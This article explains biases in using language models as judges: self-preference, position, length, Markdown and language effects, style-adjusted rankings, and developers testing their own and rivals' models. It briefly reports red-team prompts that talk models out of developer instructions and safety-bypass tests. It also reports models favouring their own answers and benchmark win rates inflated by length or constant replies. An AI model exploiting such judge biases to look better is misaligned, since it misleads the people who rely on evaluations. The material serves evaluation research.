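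However, dropping the references did not remove the self-bias. On Bemba it shrank from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini, but grew from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude. Easier texts may help every model, so an author that avoids difficult sentences does not necessarily gain an advantage over the others.

### Why a model does better on its own texts

Xu and colleagues trace part of the advantage to repetitive writing. The instructions asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara were still more similar to each other than to the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts also got stuck repeating the same phrases, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

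In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. When it translated the text, it replaced the repetition with a normal English phrase about carrying out various other activities. Such repairs were uncommon, but Gemini made them more often than the other models did. When all three models translated Gemini's faulty Bemba texts, 81% of Gemini's translations kept the repetition, compared with 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's.

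The researchers propose generating more texts than the test needs and keeping the most varied. From each set of 200, they selected the 50 texts least like the author's others and the 50 most like them. With MetricX as the judge, the varied texts gave a self-bias closer to zero than the similar ones did for all three models: −0.17 instead of −0.24 for Gemini, −0.20 instead of −0.30 for GPT-4.1, and 0.05 instead of −0.21 for Claude.

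Variety helped less when the author also judged the translations, because choosing better texts cannot do much to correct a judge's preference for its own translations. Claude's self-bias shrank only from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

Self-bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English, which they all do well. In translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, it stayed within about 0.15 of zero and was slightly positive for some models.

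### Does the effect extend beyond translation?

Most office tasks are in widely used languages and don't involve translation, so these large figures may not apply to them. In one test closer to ordinary use, Xu and colleagues had each model write open-ended prompts like those people submit to Chatbot Arena, then score all three models' replies.

| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
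|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| Korean | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Bemba | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.18 |

The paper describes self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself about as much in English as in Bemba. The paper marks none of these figures as statistically significant, so they are weak evidence either way.

The larger weakness is that the study uses the other two models' judgments as the ground truth. If Claude were the best translator from Bemba and the other two models could not detect this, its accurate judgment of itself would count as bias. MetricX independently checks the effect of writing the texts, but not the effect of judging them. The researchers acknowledge that human rankings would be a better standard.

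Model-written tests were more dependable when the author was not a contestant. All three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba. Their judgments agreed closely, differing mainly in how GPT-4.1 treated Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models. Model-written tests can therefore still reveal a large difference in quality, but tests written by the contestants are least reliable when the contestants are close in quality.

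### Tests that developers write for their own models

Developers' staff also write tests of their own models, and may favour those models in ways unrelated to the models' writing habits. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one such test in unusual detail. Each model received 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics, with one request in each pair from each of two opposing sides. A model did well if it helped both sides equally well, which Anthropic calls even-handedness.

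Several features of the test could have helped Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed and gave it a system prompt (standing instructions) to behave this way. Grok 4 and Llama 4 had their own system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own.

Gemini still scored highest at 97%, followed by Grok at 96%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic describes as similar to the top two. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%.

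The result for Gemini is more convincing than the result for GPT-5 because Gemini matched or beat Claude even though Claude had the known advantages. Claude's five- or six-point lead over GPT-5 could reflect a real difference between the models, their different system prompts, or both. Anthropic warns that such prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness and that it could not keep every condition equal.

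The choice of grader seems to have mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to replies that looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether such replies pass.

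A second measure in the same test counts how often a model acknowledges opposing views, for instance with a sentence beginning "however". Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, ahead of Grok at 34% and Llama at 31%. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss different perspectives on controversial subjects, so the measure favors a behavior the company deliberately taught it. Someone who wanted a persuasive essay might prefer an answer without the caveats.

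### When the author's own model is at a disadvantage

Writing the tasks can also disadvantage the author. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) cautioned that the comparison was not exact, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

One of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model keeps to a developer's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. Human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models until something worked, and OpenAI replayed those conversations word for word with Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than OpenAI's best model, o3. OpenAI had expected this because the attacks exploited weaknesses in its own models. Claude may have had other weaknesses that the testers hadn't looked for.

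Automatic selection of questions can create the same disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined a method that makes a test harder by removing questions that are easy for a chosen model. Models built on the same base as the chosen model never rose in the rankings after the filtering. A developer that tests a rival on tasks its own model failed may therefore report a lead for the rival that would disappear on ordinary tasks.

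Claude's results on OpenAI's tests were mixed. On attempts to bypass safety training, it did worse than o3 and o4-mini overall, though in one scenario it matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by the automatic grader. On factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. The task author could therefore favour Claude on these questions by choosing a scoring rule that penalises false answers, or favour OpenAI's models by choosing one that rewards answering.

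Anthropic's tests also put a competitor ahead. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary, cautions that Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models for scoring and that most of its tests used a text-based set-up that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. If these problems favoured Claude, o3's lead is even more credible. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, the office-work test on which GDPval-AA is based, it likewise reported that a Claude model was ahead.

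A developer that publishes a rival's lead has at least not hidden an unwelcome result, but its tasks may still have narrowed that lead, or widened it if the developer built them from its own model's failures. Such problems are easier to see when developers run their own tests on each other's models, but these exchanges remain uncommon. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies nearly agreed on another exchange in 2026 but abandoned it after it had reached the contract stage.

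### What outside authors and hidden questions can fix

Another organisation can also correct a test after publication, as Google DeepMind did with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. Its 1,000-question revision, SimpleQA Verified, addresses wrong answers in the key, an uneven spread of topics and redundant questions. Yuan and colleagues found the first two faults in model-written tests, but in SimpleQA these faults did not necessarily favour OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind is not a neutral party either, because it has its own models to promote.

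A developer cannot tune a system on questions that are hidden from it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. A hidden test can still have a faulty answer key or too many tasks that suit one contestant, and secrecy makes these problems harder for outsiders to find.

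## Order, length and formatting as causes of a judge's choice

Even when a neutral author writes the tasks, the judge may prefer an answer for its position, length, formatting or language rather than its quality. Randomising the order can cancel out the effect of position, but not the other three.

### Swapping the order

Showing each pair in both orders also measures position bias. A judge that picks the answer in the same position both times has chosen a different answer each time. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which this happens.

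*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges from the open model families Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, which compared answers from the same families to 194 prompts. The judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of comparisons when the order of the two answers was swapped. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. Across all verdicts, the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

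Random inconsistency alone can't explain a true rate above 50%. Suppose a judge has a real preference and follows it with probability p each time, whatever the order. It names different winners if it follows its preference once and departs from it once, so

reversal rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, when the judge is tossing a coin, and the rate is then exactly 50%. A judge that follows position can exceed it. If it picks the first answer with probability q regardless of content, it names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice:

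reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, and Yi's 53.4% to about 0.63. Each judge saw 1,164 pairs, enough to rule out luck as the reason Gemma's rate exceeded 50%. Rates below 50% do not show that Llama and Qwen are free of position bias, because mild position bias and random errors can also produce such rates.

If a judge picks the first answer 88% of the time, a model whose answers always come first would win 88% of comparisons, whatever their quality. In the invented case where A won 47 of 50 comparisons (94%), position could explain much of A's win rate, but only if the company usually put A's answers in the position the judge favoured.

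### The favoured position can change

Some judges favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which order affected the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 in a test with short factual answers, so a result from one task and prompt may not hold for another.

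The layout of the prompt can reverse the direction of a judge's position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, seeing each pair in both orders. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

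*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found much less position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, in five judges tested in 2025. But the test used pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is an easy verdict. The same judges were less consistent on real answers. Counting a verdict as a tie when it reversed with the order of the answers raised their share of ties by about 8 to 18 percentage points, although some of those reversals may have been random.

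### What ties throw away

If a judge's choice reverses when the two answers swap places, counting the pair as a tie stops position from favouring either contestant, but it also hides real preferences. Suppose a judge would choose A over B 73% of the time if order did not matter, which is a lead of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and has a bias of 2 towards the first answer on the same scale. A then wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, and the choice reverses in about 71% of pairs. Counting those pairs as ties gives A a win rate of 61% and dropping them gives 88%, neither of which is close to 73%.

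Awuni and colleagues mainly studied favouritism between related models. They measured it at 0.067 when they counted reversals as ties and at 0.211 when they used only the consistent pairs. They do not treat the higher figure as correct, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and come disproportionately from the more consistent judges.

Ties can also replace correct verdicts. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other often looks more attractive. Swapping lowered the accuracy of all five of Soumik's judges on this set, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-4o. LLMBar's answer key has no ties, so every tie counted as a mistake. On MT-Bench, where people did declare ties, swapping slightly improved the judges' agreement with the human verdicts.

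An alternative is to keep both verdicts and estimate the pull of position with an extra term, κ:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_first − θ_second + κ)))

A positive κ favours the first answer, and a negative κ favours the second. In the example above, fitting this formula would recover both the pull of 2 and A's lead of 1. *DIAL* (2026) traces this treatment of order to statistical work from the 1970s. The method needs both orders in the data, and this simple form assumes that the pull is the same for every pair.

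Changing the judge's instructions can make reversals more or less common. In the Guardian study, allowing the verdict "equal" increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. When judges had to pick a winner, asking for a separate verdict on each of four criteria, such as fluency, also increased disagreement in seven of eight settings. But among judges that gave separate verdicts, combining the "equal" option with a required written analysis of the summaries before judging cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. These judges also made fewer decisions, naming the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs, and no human checked whether the pairs they called equal were equal.

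### Length and formatting

To isolate the effect of formatting, Soumik presented the same answers to 50 questions in plain prose and in Markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both presentation orders. A score of 0.76 is equivalent to an 88% win rate for Markdown.

The length test paired a short answer with an expanded version meant to add no facts. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer text. The last column gives the share of Markdown choices on the 30 formatting pairs that two people also judged.

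| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Chose Markdown on 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |

The two human judges chose Markdown 57% of the time. This figure is rough, because one of the judges was Soumik and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the error would have to be very large to explain the gap between them and the Gemini models.

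The direction of length bias varied between judges. Claude slightly preferred the shorter text, while Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer one. All five judges still chose longer answers when the extra text was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their original length, the judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Judges that seem to prefer longer answers may be responding to apparent substance. In a test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equally accurate answers, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. Among the 15 judges tested, this bias was greatest in cheap models. The fitted figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the more elaborate of two equally accurate answers about 86% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 53%. The results for some of the strongest judges come from only one or two sets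 of 30 answers, and newer models may behave differently.

One side can win far more often even when the difference in length is small. In the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had a program count the words and send each summary back until it was about a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

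Better instructions can raise a judge's agreement with people without removing all of its biases. Soumik compared nine strategies, including a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and a combination of both with order swapping. The combination raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its formatting bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered that bias to 0.49, but it gave GPT-4o, which had been neutral on length, a bias of 0.26 towards longer answers.

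### The language of an answer

Language affects a judge's choice when contestants answer the same question in different languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions. In each pair, one answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English but 70% when it is in Swahili, the 20-point gap indicates a preference for English.

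Most judges favoured English when the question was in English, despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, the results depended on the judge. Aya Expanse still mostly preferred English, while M-Prometheus mostly preferred the language of the question.

Judges may favour English because they have seen more of it and prefer text they find predictable. For M-Prometheus, preference correlated only modestly with how surprising the text was, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Language still affected the verdict when the answers were equally predictable, most strongly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

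Even when both answers were in the same language, judges were more accurate in European languages than in Asian or African ones. A company that tests a model in several languages should therefore check the judge's accuracy in each one.

### Why direct comparison can strengthen a cue

Seeing two answers side by side makes their differences stand out, including ones that should not matter. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Comparative Trap* by having judges either compare two answers or score each one separately. They used 319 LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer had been made to look better, along with ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that matched the human choice.

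| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared directly | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Direct comparison was worse on the misleading pairs and better on the ordinary ones. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues read, the judge correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses but chose that answer anyway. Having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68% to 78%, but hardly changed GPT-4o's.

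Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a judge had rejected, rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. With four open models as judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases when the judges scored the answers separately. Some rewrites may have improved the answers, but both methods used the same rewrites.

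Separate scoring may show this resistance partly because its scale is coarse. When two answers were designed to be equally good, judges scoring them separately on a seven-point scale gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing them directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. A coarse scale can hide small improvements as well as small biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that separate scores can also be affected by the order of the items in the scoring rubric.

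### How one cue can decide nearly every comparison

A cue produces a near-unanimous result when it appears in almost all of one contestant's answers and few of the other's. Suppose A always writes in Markdown, B always writes in prose, and their content is equally good. Soumik's figures imply that A would win 88% of comparisons across all topics with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time on the mathematics questions, so A would win all of those comparisons. If A used Markdown in only half of its answers and won half of the rest, its win rate on mathematics would fall to 75%.

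A strong cue can also outweigh a real advantage held by the other contestant. Suppose B would win 73% of comparisons against A if both used the same format. If only A uses Markdown, a judge whose preference for Markdown would turn an even contest into a 94% win rate will choose A 85% of the time. In an extreme case, giving the same response to every prompt, with no real content, achieved a high win rate on an automatic benchmark.

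Neither swapping the order nor adding more tasks removes such an advantage.

### Adjusting the ratings for style

The usual statistical remedy is to estimate a cue's effect on the verdicts and subtract it. AlpacaEval did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) because developers could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the task, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The benchmark then reports the win rate expected if the answers were equally long.

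Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γ × zij)))

Here zij is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference affects the vote. For length, z is based on the difference in tokens (the word fragments that models process) divided by the total for both answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The full version has a separate γ for each of length, headings, bold text and lists.

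After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. The votes came from people, so people, like model judges, respond to style. Leaderboards have since adjusted for more features, such as loading time in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) and positive tone in a version that Arena has added.

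This regression assumes that, for a given pair of models, longer answers are not also better. If a model writes more when it works through a problem carefully, the regression may attribute some of the benefit of that care to style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised experiments as a better test.

The regression also needs contestants whose style varies. If A always uses Markdown and B never does, z is the same in every comparison, and the regression can estimate only the sum of A's lead in quality and its advantage from style. For 47 wins and 3 losses, that sum is about 2.75, which could be all quality, all style or any mixture of the two. The software may still print an adjusted score, but the split between quality and style then comes from an assumption built into the calculation.

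Xu and colleagues proved this in general for ranking single answers that each have one fixed style. In their tests, even 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of a preference came from content and how much from style. They solved this by presenting the same content in two styles. Any consistent preference between those versions must come from style or position, and swapping the order separates the two. The company could have someone reformat A's and B's answers without changing their content, then check whether A still wins when the formats match.

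### When length or formatting is a merit

Correcting for length can also remove real differences in quality. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. When Xu and colleagues corrected for length, their method identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. Correction helped on one group of LLMBar pairs, where the longer answer was better in only 13% of cases but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%. A correction for length and formatting, fitted using the human labels, raised agreement with those labels from 58% to 86%.

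The same feature can be useful in one task and worthless in another. Headings and code blocks can make a technical answer easier to follow, which may explain part of the strong preference for Markdown on mathematics and coding questions. Most of the judges in Soumik's test had a much weaker preference for Markdown in creative writing. A longer legal memo deserves credit for its extra length if it covers another deadline, but not if it repeats its conclusion three times.

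The organiser needs to decide before the test which features readers would value. If the client requires a formatted memo, formatting belongs in the scoring rubric. If both systems' answers will go into the same template, the judge should see them in that template.

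## Whether a judge favours its own answers or they are better

When a model judges a comparison that includes its own answer, it often chooses that answer. The answer may be better, or the model may be showing self-preference, which means favouring its own answer more than the answer's quality justifies. Suppose that in the invented case where system A won 47 of 50 comparisons, the judge had been system A itself instead of a related model. The 94% win rate would not show how many times A's answer was actually better.

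To measure self-preference, researchers therefore need a separate estimate of how many wins the model deserved. They have tried answer keys, verdicts from other models, and pairs of equally good answers, with very different results.

### Recognising one's own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an early study of whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then each chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. When two models judged the same pairs, the shares of the wins they gave themselves always added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 gives itself 80% of the wins against GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gives itself 50% against GPT-4, at least one of those shares is too high.

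Self-preference could explain this total, but so could a poor judge. GPT-4's 80% may reflect better summaries, while GPT-3.5 may be choosing at random. GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

The models could also recognise their own work to some extent. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After further training on this task with 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Across versions of the models trained in different ways, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove it.

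### Comparing verdicts with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with an answer key: mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. From the pairs with exactly one correct answer, the researchers calculated two rates:

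legitimate self-preference = own correct answers chosen / all own answers chosen

harmful self-preference = own wrong answers chosen / all own wrong answers

Strong models were usually right when they chose their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time. Models that solved more tasks were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the subject.

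However, stronger models also tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Both findings can be true because strong models give fewer wrong answers. Suppose model A is correct in 90 of 100 pairs where exactly one answer is right, and as the judge it chooses all 90 of its correct answers and eight of its ten wrong ones. Its self-preference is legitimate in 90 of the 98 pairs where it chooses itself, or 92%, but it also chooses itself in 80% of the pairs where it is wrong. This gives it a win rate of 98% instead of the 90% it should have.

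A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring its own answers. A model that makes an algebra mistake when solving a problem may make the same mistake when checking a solution. It would then approve any answer with that mistake, whoever wrote it.

Reasoning before the verdict substantially lowered the harmful rate in mathematics and on factual questions, and judges that reasoned at length had the lowest rates. But those judges were separate models built on the same base models, so they differed in more than the length of their reasoning.

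### Comparing verdicts with other judges

Most writing tasks have no answer key, so in *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) to estimate the win rate a judge deserves. They call these models the gold judges. A judge's DBG score is the win rate it gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it.

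Suppose the judge's own answer leads its rival's by δ in quality on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge adds a bias b in its own favour. Then

DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here σ(x) is the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a lead of x. A bias of 1 raises a deserved win rate of 50% to 73%, which gives a DBG score of 23 points. The same bias raises a deserved 85% to 94%, which gives a score of only 9. A judge can therefore have a considerable bias but a small score when the comparison is lopsided.

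Comparison with the gold judges sometimes changed which model appeared to favour itself. When Qwen2.5-72B was compared with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%. By the gold judges' standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points. Without the gold judges, the difference between the two models' verdicts would have looked like self-preference by Qwen.

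Small models had much higher DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Guessing may explain much of this gap. A judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 without any favouritism.

Style explains another part. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. The judge seems to have favoured a style that its own answers happened to have.

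The gold judges are also an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model, they gave the large model a 66% win rate and people gave it 63%, but the judges and people agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

How ties are counted can reverse the conclusion about whether a judge favours itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B in both orders. It consistently chose itself on 51.8% of pairs and Llama on 1.8%, and on the rest its choice changed with the order. Its win rate is 97% if those reversals are excluded but 75% if each counts as half a win, compared with 88% according to the gold judges.

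### Pairs of equally good answers

Another approach uses only pairs that should be ties. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Three experts sorted deliberately difficult cases by quality and agreed with this classification on 79.8% of pairs.

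Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues define the bias as

bias = share of pairs on which the judge chooses its own answer both times − baseline

For the baseline, the judge compares pairs of equally good answers by other models, and the researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target. The baseline is the share of these pairs on which the judge chooses the target both times. The table shows six of the 20 judges.

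| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 42% | +15 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 40% | 37% | +2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral.

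More capable judges were not less biased. Yang and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of clearly unequal quality, and 13 of the 20 chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured other models by more than 8 points, and only three fell in between. A neutral bias score is also not enough to recommend a judge. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no bias but chose the better answer in only 51% of the clearly unequal pairs.

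Subtracting the baseline corrects only for a judge's inconsistency, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes a general preference for length or style. Either answer in an outside pair can be the target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own.

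Four judges that favoured their own answers showed 31.5% less bias on average when they made a choice on each of five criteria and the majority of those choices decided the winner. Asking them to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased their bias slightly.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to separate favouritism from a judge's ordinary mistakes. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Let M be the share of those better answers that it chooses, and U the share of its worse answers that it chooses anyway. The judge then gives itself a win rate of a × M + (1 − a) × U. Subtracting the deserved win rate, a, leaves

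bias = (1 − a) × U − a × (1 − M)

Suppose model A has the better answer in a fraction a of comparisons. As judge, it picks its own answer in a fraction M of the comparisons where that answer is better, and in a fraction U of those where it is worse. The win rate it reports for itself differs from a because of two errors. Unearned credit, (1 − a) × U, is the share of comparisons where it picks its own worse answer, and unrecognised merit, a × (1 − M), is the share where it rejects its own better one. For example, if A has the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, and picks 54 of those 60 answers and 20 of its 40 worse ones, it reports 74 wins instead of 60. Unearned credit adds 20 wins and unrecognised merit removes 6.

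Those 20 unearned wins could come from favouritism or from uncertainty, since a judge that guesses also chooses half of its worse answers. To find out, Roytburg and colleagues kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship made no difference. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates:

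self-preference = share of own worse answers chosen − share of other models' worse answers chosen

They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen teams, with 37,448 pairs in total. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference measured without the control. About half of the results were still statistically significant with the control. The table shows some individual cases, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

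| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65% | 42% | +23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 44% | 21% | +23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33% | 38% | −5 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |

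Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model with the very high DBG score, seems to have been guessing. Qwen2.5-72B's rate of 54% in mathematics is lower than the 86% Chen, Wei and colleagues reported, partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities behind the judge's votes instead of counting its final verdicts.

The 89.6% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of how often judges chose their own worse answers, which any imperfect judge will sometimes do. Uncertainty explains 63% of Qwen2.5-72B's original rate, but the remaining 20 points are still a strong preference. Averages also hide differences between judges. The average reduction in mathematics was 98.8%, partly because several judges with a negative preference offset those that clearly favoured themselves.

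The effect of self-preference on a judge's own win rate depends on how often its answer is the worse one. If a judge picked its own worse answers 20 percentage points more often than an unbiased judge would, its win rate would rise by 10 points if it deserved 50%, but by only 3 points if it deserved 85%.

Larger models still tended to show more self-preference after the control, which partly supports the warning about strong judges. The evidence for any one model can be limited, though. The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B, for example, comes from only 20 questions. The control also changed which judges looked worst, moving Qwen2.5-72B from the third-lowest rate among 11 judges in programming to the highest. Reasoning before the verdict no longer reliably reduced self-preference and sometimes increased it, notably for Qwen models.

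### What the control can miss

The control assumes that the two worse answers are about equally bad. One mathematics solution may contain a slip in the last line while another makes no sense, and a competent judge would find the slip harder to spot. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only replacements from models of similar ability. The results were similar but noisier.

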